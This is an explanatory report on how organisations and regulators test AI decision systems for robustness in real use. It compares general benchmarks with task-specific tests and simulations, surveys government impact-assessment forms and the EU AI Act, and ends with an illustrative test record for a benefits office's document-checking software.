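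Passing a retest is limited evidence that a chatbot is reliable. Suppose the office's chatbot gives one claimant in a test of 100 the wrong deadline, and developers correct the fault and repeat the same 100 conversations. If there are no failures, they have fixed that conversation, but perhaps not similar ones. Even if 100 new conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. The office should therefore keep some test cases hidden from the developers, and use many more of them to test for failures it considers unacceptable.

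IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation tried this kind of testing in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that had deployed AI applications with specialist testers. The pilot's 2025 report concluded that the risks worth testing depend on context, that suitable test data rarely exists at the start, and that testers may need to look inside an application as well as at its outputs. A longer-running sandbox followed later that year. Singapore AISI recommends both as examples for outside evaluators with limited resources. Organisations that volunteer for such programmes may be better prepared than most, so others may find the process harder.

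### Tests based on likely failures

Developers of medical AI often publish little evidence of robustness. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined over 50 biomedical foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many medical tasks. The table shows how common each type of evidence was. Some models had more than one type.

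| Evidence of robustness | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Consistent performance on several datasets | 33.3% |
| None | 31.4% |
| Tests on data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Tests on shifted data | 5.9% |
| Tests on synthetic data | 3.9% |

The most common evidence is weak because usually nobody knows how the datasets are related. A model could do equally well on three sets of scans because all three came from the same brand of scanner. But the survey covers only published tests, and some developers may have run others privately.

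For each task, Xian and colleagues propose writing a robustness specification, a list of the situations that matter most. Their example for a pharmacy chatbot includes missing patient details, harmful drug combinations, dosage limits, products that are out of stock, typing errors and requests for prescription drugs. The chatbot should sometimes refuse, as when a customer asks for a drug it isn't allowed to supply. Their list for software that drafts reports on MRI scans includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common image faults and pictures that don't show human anatomy.

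They contrast this with tests that allow any change up to a fixed size, such as a certain number of edited letters. The size of a change can be a poor guide to its importance. Adding one zero turns a dose of 10 mg into 100 mg and changes the right answer. Replacing "paracetamol" with "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug, changes most of the letters but should not change the advice.

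The proposal takes fewer resources than a full simulation and uses existing specialised tests. But the article reports no experiment showing that such lists catch more harmful failures than general suites. The items also need numbers before anyone can test them. "Partly missing patient information" could mean one missing allergy or an almost empty record, and the list doesn't state how often either happens or how many mistakes are acceptable. Several entries, such as typing errors and off-topic requests, would apply to almost any chatbot, so in practice a specification is partly a general test.

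### How much a cross-sector standard can settle

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a series on the robustness of neural networks called ISO/IEC 24029. Tamponi and colleagues describe the three groups of methods in its first part:

- Statistical methods measure how far performance drops compared with results on undisturbed data.
- Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds, but depend on restrictive assumptions.
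- Empirical methods use experiments, observation and expert judgement.

The benefits office could use all three methods. It could measure how many more mistakes its software makes on blurred pages, try to prove that no brightness change below 5% alters the answer for a given page, and ask caseworkers to test the software on difficult claims. The office would still have to decide whether to focus on blur, brightness or something else, and how many mistakes to accept.

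Part 2 covers formal methods in more detail. A Part 3 on deliberate attacks and distribution shift was planned when Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025. They doubted that it could cover every context, and noted that the series is limited to neural networks. They report that Part 1 describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do.

Tamponi and colleagues discuss European standards meant to help developers meet the AI Act's robustness requirement. In a report, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre calls for a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary. The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies also allows specifications for particular uses where relevant. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that cross-sector standards alone would leave developers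 too much freedom to choose convenient tests.

Tamponi and colleagues use the two medical networks described earlier to show that even similar systems can need very different tests. One team attacked the kidney-cancer network, and the other moved the tuberculosis network from Chinese to American X-rays. Both teams measured how well the network separated healthy from diseased cases before and after the change.

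The comparison is stronger evidence that researchers choose different tests than that the systems need different tests. The kidney-cancer network was also moved from a cancer genome archive to images from the University of Aachen, so a change of hospital could affect it too. Hospitals that buy either system would probably want both kinds of test. In the tuberculosis study, the Chinese images showed confirmed cases, while the American ones showed features associated with tuberculosis, so part of any drop in performance could come from the difference in what the labels meant. A standard for medical imaging could require developers to consider both attacks and new hospitals, and to explain why if they leave either out.

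Tamponi and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale. Cross-sector standards would set shared terms and principles, and sector standards would list the relevant risks and disturbances. A public repository would link these to suitable tests, and developers could suggest new methods without waiting for a standard to change. The repository would help the office find a test for photographed documents, but the office would still have to choose its own pass mark. The repository would also need editors who can reject weak tests. Otherwise, developers could again pick the easiest one.

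### Requirements for robustness audits

Auditors judge whether testers' results support a particular claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) derives 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies. When 128 researchers and practitioners rated the requirements, about 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The team added a requirement after two participants raised the problem of models, data and services that a system depends on but the auditor can't fully inspect.

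The final list of 44 requirements covers both general and specific testing. Auditors should use standard measures where these exist, so that people can compare results. They should also adapt disturbances, tests and pass marks to the system's field. The list also requires auditors to state the boundary of the system, the conditions tested and the reasons for any exclusions.

These demands are compatible if auditors standardise some parts of a test and adapt others. For instance, ten benefits agencies could use the same definition of a wrongly stopped claim and report the error rate separately for blurred, incomplete and outdated documents. Each agency could then weight those rates by how often it receives each kind of document, and set its own pass mark. Comparing agencies would still need care, because one agency's blurred documents might be harder to read than another's.

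The survey is weaker evidence on how to spend a limited budget. Participants rated each requirement separately and didn't have to say whether they would give up comparability for a better match to one use. Only 8.3% of the people invited replied, and the team has not yet tested the requirements in real audits.

| Procedure | Where it starts | What determines the amount of testing | Use of general tests |
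|---|---|---|---|
| V&V 40 and FDA | A question about the real world | Influence and consequence | Evidence if relevant to the context of use |
| Singapore AISI | Risks of one application | Likelihood and impact of each failure | An early check |
| Xian and colleagues | Priority situations in one task | The priorities chosen | Building blocks for the specification |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | A neural network | Mostly left to the developer | The main source of methods |
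| Owotogbe and colleagues | A claim and its scope | The evidence needed to support the claim | Standard measures where available |

### The case for general tests

The simplest argument for a general test is that it is cheaper. Its creators have already collected the data and established the right answers, and many organisations can share the expense. A specific test is worth more if it is likely to change a decision. With the invented figures from earlier, the benefits office would make 52 fewer mistakes per 1,000 difficult uploads if it chose product B over A. If it receives 20,000 such uploads a year and each mistake costs £15 in staff time, B would save £15,600 a year.

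Suppose the office thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a specific test will make it switch to B. The expected saving is then £3,900 a year, so a test costing £40,000 would take over ten years to pay for itself. If twenty similar offices split the cost, each would recover its £2,000 share in about six months. These figures leave out the harm to claimants, which could easily justify the test for a single office if wrong flags make people lose their homes.

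General tests also make results easier to compare, an advantage that grows with the number of products and buyers. If every supplier designs its own specific test, the difference between a 95% score from one and a 90% score from another may reflect only the difficulty of the tests. An agency can avoid this by running its own specific test on every product, but agencies with different claims may learn little from the results.

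Independence matters because developers can build the same mistaken assumption into a product and its test. If they assume that all claimants photograph one page at a time, neither the software nor the simulation will handle two payslips in one picture. People who have never seen the product may include such a picture in a general suite. A general suite is less independent once developers have trained their product to do well on it.

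Comparing two lists of dangers can also give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose caseworkers list 20 dangers, an outside team lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The outside team found 12 of the caseworkers' 20 dangers, or 60%. If it found 60% of all dangers, there are 15/0.6 = 25 in total. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because some dangers are hard for anyone to think of. A general suite can serve as one of the lists. The Department of Defense warns that simulations may omit unanticipated events, which is a good reason to use one.

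General tests are hardest to avoid for systems with many uses. A company that sells a language model to thousands of businesses can't simulate all their work, and even a single application may accept almost any request. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA warned that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit medical devices that use generative AI (quoted in Digital Health Insights).

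An FDA paper suggests assessing generative AI-enabled medical devices somewhat as doctors are assessed. Reviewers would combine benchmarks of basic competence with clinical confirmation suited to the technology, according to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) notes that the FDA paper is not meant as guidance for manufacturers.

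The comparison with doctors supports using both kinds of test. Examiners can test doctors on a sample of questions because people who answer them well usually have related skills. That assumption is less safe for AI, since CSET's study found that improving one kind of reliability often left the others unchanged. A general benchmark could therefore rule out an incompetent device, but clinical tests would be needed to show whether a competent one works in its intended role.

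### An order of decisions

These procedures can be combined into a sequence that starts with cheap checks and adds specific tests where they could change the decision:

1. State the decision and the question behind it. The benefits office might ask whether the software can stop incomplete claims without a caseworker checking each flag.
2. Rate the software's influence and the consequence of each type of error. If the risk is too high for the available evidence, consider giving the software a smaller role.
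3. Define the system's boundary, including outside suppliers. List the likely failures, decide which are unacceptable and set pass marks before testing.
4. Look for general test results that cover the listed conditions. Reject products that clearly fail in conditions the office will meet, and apply the office's own frequencies to the results for the rest.
5. Decide whether the remaining uncertainty matters. For a low-risk use, the general results may be enough if the test documents resemble the office's own and no plausible mix of cases would change the choice.
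6. Otherwise, build a specific test around the uncertainty. Past claims may be enough to study unfamiliar layouts, while a question about how claimants respond to letters needs a closed-loop simulation or real people.
7. Compare a sample of simulated results with real ones, and do more of this when the simulation has more influence on the decision.
8. Repeat the relevant tests when the software, the claimants or the rules change.

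An organisation should use both kinds of test when the software has a lot of influence and its errors could do serious harm. Both are also useful when a developer sells one system for many purposes, or when the people who designed the specific test also designed the product. In these cases, the general test checks the list of dangers, and the specific test better estimates performance in use.

If a product passes the general test but fails a sound specific one, the office should not use it for that job. If it fails the general test but passes the specific one, the office should find out whether the conditions that caused the failure could occur in its own work. Software that can't read tilted photographs may be fine while staff scan every document at the counter, but the office would have to test it again before letting claimants send pictures from their phones.

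## What assessments must record and what published records show

If the benefits office approves software only for scans made at its counter, staff who join later will know about that limit only if someone has recorded it. Several governments require or recommend written assessments of automated decision systems. Their forms cover purpose, privacy and fairness in detail, but most require little information about test conditions.

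### Who has to complete an assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support decisions about people. The assessment assigns the system an impact level from 1 to 4. At level 2 and above, outside experts must also review the system, following the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

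The Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *AI Impact Assessment* (2024) is compulsory for every AI system the ministry puts into use, including pilots. New Zealand's agencies can adapt their assessment form. The European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation that drafts model laws, has written a questionnaire that any legislature could adopt.

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

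### Whether the test has to match the use

New Zealand comes closest to asking about simulation validity. Its government's *Algorithm Impact Assessment (AIA) Questionnaire* asks for test results, including whether the algorithm performed accurately for its stated purpose and how it compares with current practice. The *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* (2023) tells agencies to explain "how similar the testing data and environment are" to the real ones. An office that tested its software on scans made at its counter would therefore have to mention that its claimants use phones instead.

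The guide also shows how the need for a full assessment depends on what a system is used for. An agency that uses software to turn handwritten documents into text for an archive probably doesn't need one. If it uses the same software to read application forms for a public service, it may need one, because people whose handwriting the software reads badly could be less likely to succeed.

The Dutch ministry likewise requires a new assessment for a new purpose, such as using ship-recognition software to recognise other vehicles. It asks whether the acceptance criteria are "appropriate for the data and the purpose of the AI system", and warns that a poor choice of measure can hide complete failure. A system that should label five words in a text of 100 but labels none has 95% accuracy and zero recall. Similarly, if 5% of claims were incomplete, software that never flagged anything would be 95%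 accurate.

For high-risk systems, the ministry also asks how the team tested the system for its intended purpose. But its general question about reliability is only whether the team held back part of the data or used cross-validation, which means training and testing repeatedly on different parts of the same data. The experiments by D'Amour and colleagues showed that good results on held-out data can be poor evidence of how a system will perform with a new scanner or a new form.

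The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) include a short questionnaire and a longer one, which asks whether the test data reflect the "specific geographical, behavioural or functional setting" of use, and whether anyone tested the system for particular groups or problematic cases. Unusually, it also asks whether using the system could invalidate the data or assumptions behind it. A police force could answer that with a simulation like Ensign and colleagues', in which patrols distorted the crime records that guided later patrols.

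Canada's form focuses on the people a system serves. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments must state whether their training and test data are "representative of the clients being served" and explain how they know. They also report whether they have tested performance for people of different ages, ethnicities and languages, and for people with various disabilities.

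These questions could expose differences that an average hides, but a representative sample of clients can still have unrepresentative documents. The benefits office could pick 1,000 claimants with the right mix of ages and languages and still test only the pages they had brought to the counter. None of the form's questions about testing would draw attention to the missing phone photographs.

Before its latest amendment, the directive barely covered accuracy. It required departments to test data and models for "unintended biases and other factors that may unfairly impact the outcomes". Software that wrongly stopped 30% of claims in every group might have passed a test for bias alone. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding accuracy to this requirement. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to "enhance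 testing and monitoring", according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

The American memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, and the tests must reflect the results agencies expect in the real world. Each agency chooses the test conditions and measures.

### Results from suppliers

Most of these organisations will buy their software from suppliers, who may already have test results to offer. None of the forms specifies whether a supplier's general score is enough.

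In Canada, departments state whether a product is off the shelf and whether anyone has customised it, but the form has no separate question about the supplier's tests. The department must obtain documentation from outside developers for the peer reviewers, who assess it "without necessarily replicating the outputs". A supplier's general score could therefore reach the reviewers through the department without anyone repeating the test. Reviewers should have access to the model where possible, but the guide doesn't require them to run it on the department's own cases.

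The Dutch ministry expects teams to test and document the data and working procedures for purchased systems as well as its own. New Zealand's agencies must explain how the supplier has shown that its training data are relevant to New Zealand. This information is useful but is indirect evidence of performance, because software can perform badly after training on relevant documents or well after training on foreign ones.

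M-25-21 offers the most practical approach. If an agency can't inspect a product's code, model or data, it can query the product and observe the answers, or give the supplier test data and collect the results. The benefits office could do this with past uploads, as long as it withheld the correct answers and barred the supplier from training on the documents. New Zealand's guide recommends similar limits on suppliers' use of agency data.

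### Simulation and stress tests

None of the forms mentions simulation in its questions about testing. Canada's directive uses the word "simulators" only to define a test environment, and the directive doesn't apply to systems still in a test environment.

Canadian peer reviewers must consider whether a system will work "effectively and reliably in a real-world operational context", and they look for evidence of robustness. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* includes a question about whether there is evidence that the system has been "adequately stress tested", but its only example is handling large numbers of requests. Software could meet that standard by processing 10,000 uploads an hour without slowing down, even if it misread every dark photograph.

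Leaving out simulation lets agencies choose a method, but they can then record a success rate without stating whether it came from live cases, a replay or a language model playing the customer. Zhou and colleagues found that success rates with real and simulated customers can differ considerably, so readers need to know which figure they are looking at.

The forms also differ in whether they ask for a pass mark.

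| Form or rule | Conditions of use | Supplier's general results | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada | Test data must represent clients, or the department explains why not | Left open | No direct question |
| Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management | Intended purpose, for high-risk systems | Left open, though teams must also test purchased systems | Criteria suited to data and purpose |
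| European Law Institute | Setting, groups and problematic cases | Left open | Level needed to avoid negative consequences |
| New Zealand Government | Similarity of test and real conditions | Left open, with a question about training data | A documented definition of good performance |
| M-25-21 | Expected real-world results | Left open, with ways to test without access to the model | Left to the agency |

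New Zealand's guide gives the most complete advice on pass marks. It recommends that a group with different kinds of expertise decide how serious each type of error is and document the decision, so that data scientists can weight the errors accordingly. In the benefits office, that group would have to decide how many missed gaps are as bad as one wrongly stopped claim.

### How the answers affect a risk score

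The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores a department's answers to 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, expressed as a percentage, determines the impact level.

Suppose the benefits office has a risk score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts the system at level 3. With 60 mitigation points, the office gets the 15% deduction, which lowers its score to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and moves the system to level 2. With 59 points, the system stays at level 3 and a person has to make the final decision, which isn't required at level 2.

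Several mitigation questions are about testing processes. A department can answer them by describing a process and its measures, without reporting that the system met a particular standard. The score is therefore better evidence of how much care a system needs than of how well it works.

Another problem is that departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but for risk questions it treats ignorance as low risk. Some questions, including the one about representative data, at least let departments answer that they are unsure.

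The European Law Institute suggests reducing a system's risk score if another authority has already assessed it or a similar system. The score drops by ten points if the earlier assessment covered the same system, eight if it covered a very similar one, and four if it covered a similar one. The institute reasons that widely used systems pose less risk. But under its sample question, an earlier assessment lowers the score whatever it found, so an authority could lower a system's score by citing a report that found serious faults. The reduction would make more sense if it depended on whether the earlier test covered the same conditions and on what it found.

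### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes suppliers, which it calls providers, mainly responsible for testing high-risk systems. Under Article 9, suppliers must test a system before they sell it or anyone uses it. They must set the metrics and thresholds beforehand, and these must suit the system's intended purpose. Suppliers may also test in real-world conditions, for which the Act has separate rules.

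The supplier describes the intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. A supplier that offers software for "checking documents in benefits claims" has to test it for that purpose, but not on each office's mix of uploads. The tests that the Act requires could therefore range from a general suite to a simulation of one office, depending on how narrowly the supplier describes the purpose.

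Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Suppliers of systems that keep learning in use must also deal with feedback loops. Tamponi and colleagues' complaint that the Act gives no metrics or thresholds for robustness applies to this article.

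Annex IV lists what the supplier's technical documentation must contain. The parts most relevant to testing are:

- the testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the test data
- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and why they suit the system
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- the expected accuracy overall and for the particular groups on whom the system will be used
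- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk
- the standards that the supplier applied, or a description of what it did instead.

The two articles and the annex don't mention simulation, but a supplier that tested with simulated claimants would have to describe them as part of its procedures and data, which would give inspectors something to check.

This documentation is for the authorities. A buyer receives instructions for use, which must include the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could change it. The buyer must also use relevant and representative input data, monitor the system, arrange human oversight, and keep logs for at least six months, according to the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's questions for users of high-risk systems. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, although in similar cases they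 can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the supplier.

It is debatable whether all this would apply to the benefits office's software. The Act treats systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. It exempts some narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, an example given in its introductory text. Software that only labels a page as a payslip might qualify, but the case for exempting software that stops a claim because it flags a page as missing is much weaker.

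Suppliers have more time to prepare than the Act originally gave them. The EU Council adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026 that sets fixed dates for the rules to apply (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for systems in sensitive uses such as public benefits now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

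Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. Once the EU has officially listed a harmonised standard, suppliers that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the work by April 2025, but it was still incomplete when the Commission proposed the delay that November. Without a listed standard, a supplier has to justify its own choice of robustness tests. Even with one, the benefits office would need to check whether the standard's test conditions resemble the office's own conditions.

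### New York's rule on other employers' data

New York City has a rule about when employers can rely on other organisations' test results for hiring software. The rule covers bias, not robustness, but employers, like the benefits office, must decide whether to rely on results from elsewhere when a supplier offers them.

Under Local Law 144, employers can use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

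impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law requires employers to publish the results but sets no pass mark.

The auditor normally has to use historical data from real use of the tool, which can come from several employers. An employer can rely on an audit of other employers' data only if it has never used the tool or has given the auditor its own data. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data instead, but the published summary must explain why and describe where the test data came from.

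The rule for new users is a sensible compromise, because an employer has no records of its own before it starts. The rule for existing users offers less protection than it appears to, because pooled data can hide a large disparity at one employer. Suppose 20 employers each contribute data on the same number of people, half men and half women. At 19 of them, the tool selects 50% of men and 48% of women. At the last, which fills different jobs, it selects 50% of men but only 30% of women. Across all 20, it selects 47.1% of women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.94. The last employer can rely on this audit because it contributed data, even though its own ratio is 0.6.

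Reporting a separate result for each employer would solve the problem for employers with enough applicants. A version of the rule adapted to robustness could let the benefits office use other agencies' results when choosing a product, then require it to report its own error rates after a few months of use.

The requirement to publish has also produced few public reports. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked for audit reports from 391 employers and found 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report ignored the law or doesn't use software the law covers.

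### What the US inventory can show

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, with limited exceptions. Each agency posts a file on its own website, and OMB combines the files. In early 2026, OMB's *2025-Federal-Agency-AI-Use-Case-Inventory* contained reporting instructions and a promise to release the combined data soon.

For uses that affected rights or safety, the 2024 inventory recorded whether the agency had tested the AI in operational or real-world conditions. The possible answers distinguished benchmark tests from tests in operation, which gave readers a rough idea of how specific the evidence was. For high-impact uses, the 2025 inventory has a question about testing before deployment. Even a complete set of answers would show only how many agencies reported a test, because an agency could answer yes after a supplier's benchmark, a replay of old cases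 or a six-month trial.

Blank fields make the answers harder to interpret, as does the missing evidence in the biomedical survey by Xian and colleagues. An agency might leave the field empty because it ran no test, the system is still in development, or the person completing the form didn't have the test report. Agencies can also waive the minimum practices in some circumstances. M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to document these practices for high-impact uses, and the 2025 inventory describes an earlier period.

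Analysts can still use incomplete data if they report a range. If an inventory lists N uses, of which y report a test and b have a blank field, then

y/N ≤ share of uses with a test ≤ (y + b)/N,

provided that the answers the agencies did give are true. With 200 uses, 120 reported tests, 30 reports of no test and 50 blanks, the share lies between 60% and 85%. Dropping the blanks would give 80%, which is correct only if agencies that left the field empty test as often as those that filled it in.

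Including systems in development can also change the result, so they should be counted separately, because their tests may not be due yet. A single agency that lists one product under 40 different uses can dominate the total, so it helps to give results by agency as well.

### Published assessments in Canada and elsewhere

Canada's published assessments include explanations as well as yes-or-no answers, but they are unevenly spread across departments. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, nearly half concern systems at the immigration department, so an average over all of them would largely reflect that department's habits. The article also reports that early assessments were often left to IT staff, and that officials think the quality has improved since legal and policy experts became involved. A thin early record may therefore reflect who wrote it more than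 how well anyone tested the system.

Readers also need to check when a department completed its assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. Many questions change between the two. For example, departments first state whether they *will* assess performance for different groups and later whether they *have* done so, which means a "yes" in a design-stage record shows only that the department planned to do this.

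In a published assessment of a machine-learning model for employment insurance, the Government of Canada explains that agents manually review a random selection of claims in which no change in benefits is expected. Other agencies could copy this check. Officers also recalculate a claim if the client asks about it.

Random checks of this kind find errors that would otherwise stay hidden. If the benefits office's caseworkers looked only at flagged claims, they would find complete claims that the software had wrongly stopped, but not incomplete ones that it had let through. Canada's 2024 proposal to record every time staff overrule a system would miss the same kind of error wherever staff see only flagged cases. Complaints would rarely reveal these errors either, since few claimants complain that an office has overlooked a missing page.

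The number of checks determines what they can show. By the rule of three, 300 random checks without an error are still compatible with up to 1,000 mistakes among 100,000 claims. Spot checks take place after the system is in use, so they complement a test beforehand but can't replace it.

Other published records have gaps too. Social Security Scotland had no formal targets for its form reader, so even detailed results would not have shown whether the tool was good enough. Amsterdam's public statement that its welfare model treated groups more equally would have been easier to judge if it had listed the groups compared and the number of people in each.

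### A sample record for the benefits office

The record below illustrates how the benefits office could document its decision about product B. All the figures are invented. The error rates and the mix of uploads are the same as in the earlier comparison of products A and B.

The office tests 400 past uploads in each of four difficult conditions. Using the same number for each gives reasonably precise error rates, which the office then weights by how often the conditions occur. It sets the pass marks before testing and applies them to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, so that a system is less likely to pass by luck on a small sample.

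| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether product B can stop incomplete claims without a caseworker checking each flag |
| System tested | Version 4.2, with the office's current list of required documents |
| Conditions | Difficult uploads: 10% blurred, 10% dark, 50% incomplete, 30% in an old layout |
| Source of conditions | Random sample of last year's difficult uploads, sorted by two caseworkers |
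| General results reused | Published scores on a standard set of photographed documents, used to cut six products to two. Not used to predict error rates, because the makers of the set retook illegible photographs |
| Pass marks, agreed on 2 March | Per 100 difficult uploads: at most 9 complete claims stopped and at most 6 gaps missed. Error rate in any one condition: at most 18% |
| Test, begun on 16 March | Replay of 1,600 past uploads, with correct answers hidden from the supplier |
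| Complete claims stopped | 7.2 per 100 (interval 6.1 to 8.3): pass |
| Gaps missed | 4.0 per 100 (interval 2.7 to 5.3): pass |
| Error rate by condition | Blurred 14%, incomplete 8%, old layout 14%: pass. Dark 16% (interval 12.4% to 19.6%): fail |
| Simulation of replies to letters | 90% of 500 simulated claimants sent the right page after one letter |
| Simulation validity | 21 of 30 volunteers (70%) did so on the same tasks. The office uses the volunteers' figure for planning |
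| Untested conditions | Photographs of banking apps, handwritten notes, two documents in one picture. Together about 4% of difficult uploads |
| Decision on 20 April | Approved, except that a caseworker checks every flag on a dark photograph |
| Retest triggers | New software version, new document rules, a change of more than 0.10 in the mix of uploads, or 12 months |
| Monitoring | Caseworkers check 100 random unflagged claims a month and record every flag they overrule |

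The entry on dark photographs does not establish whether the software is good enough. The measured error rate of 16% is below the limit of 18%, but the interval extends above the limit. If the true rate is 16%, the office would need about 1,300 dark uploads to bring the upper end of the interval below 18%. Until then, a caseworker's check is a reasonable precaution.

The volunteers' results change the estimate of how many staff the office needs. The office receives about 10,000 incomplete uploads a year, and the software flags 9,200 of them. If 90% of claimants sent the right page after one letter, 920 would need more help. At the volunteers' rate of 70%, 2,760 would. With only 30 volunteers, the true rate could be from about 50% to 85%, so the office should replace this estimate with real figures after the first few months.

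The untested conditions could raise the error rate on difficult uploads to 14.8% at worst, as in the earlier comparison of A and B. This would mainly harm particular people, such as claimants who bank only by phone, so the office should test their photographs first.

The trigger of 0.10 is a total variation distance between the tested mix and the current one. A change of that size could alter the software's overall error rate by at most 0.8 points if the rate within each condition stayed the same. Chance alone would usually produce a distance of about 0.03 in a sample of 400 uploads, so the office can check the mix regularly without causing frequent retests.
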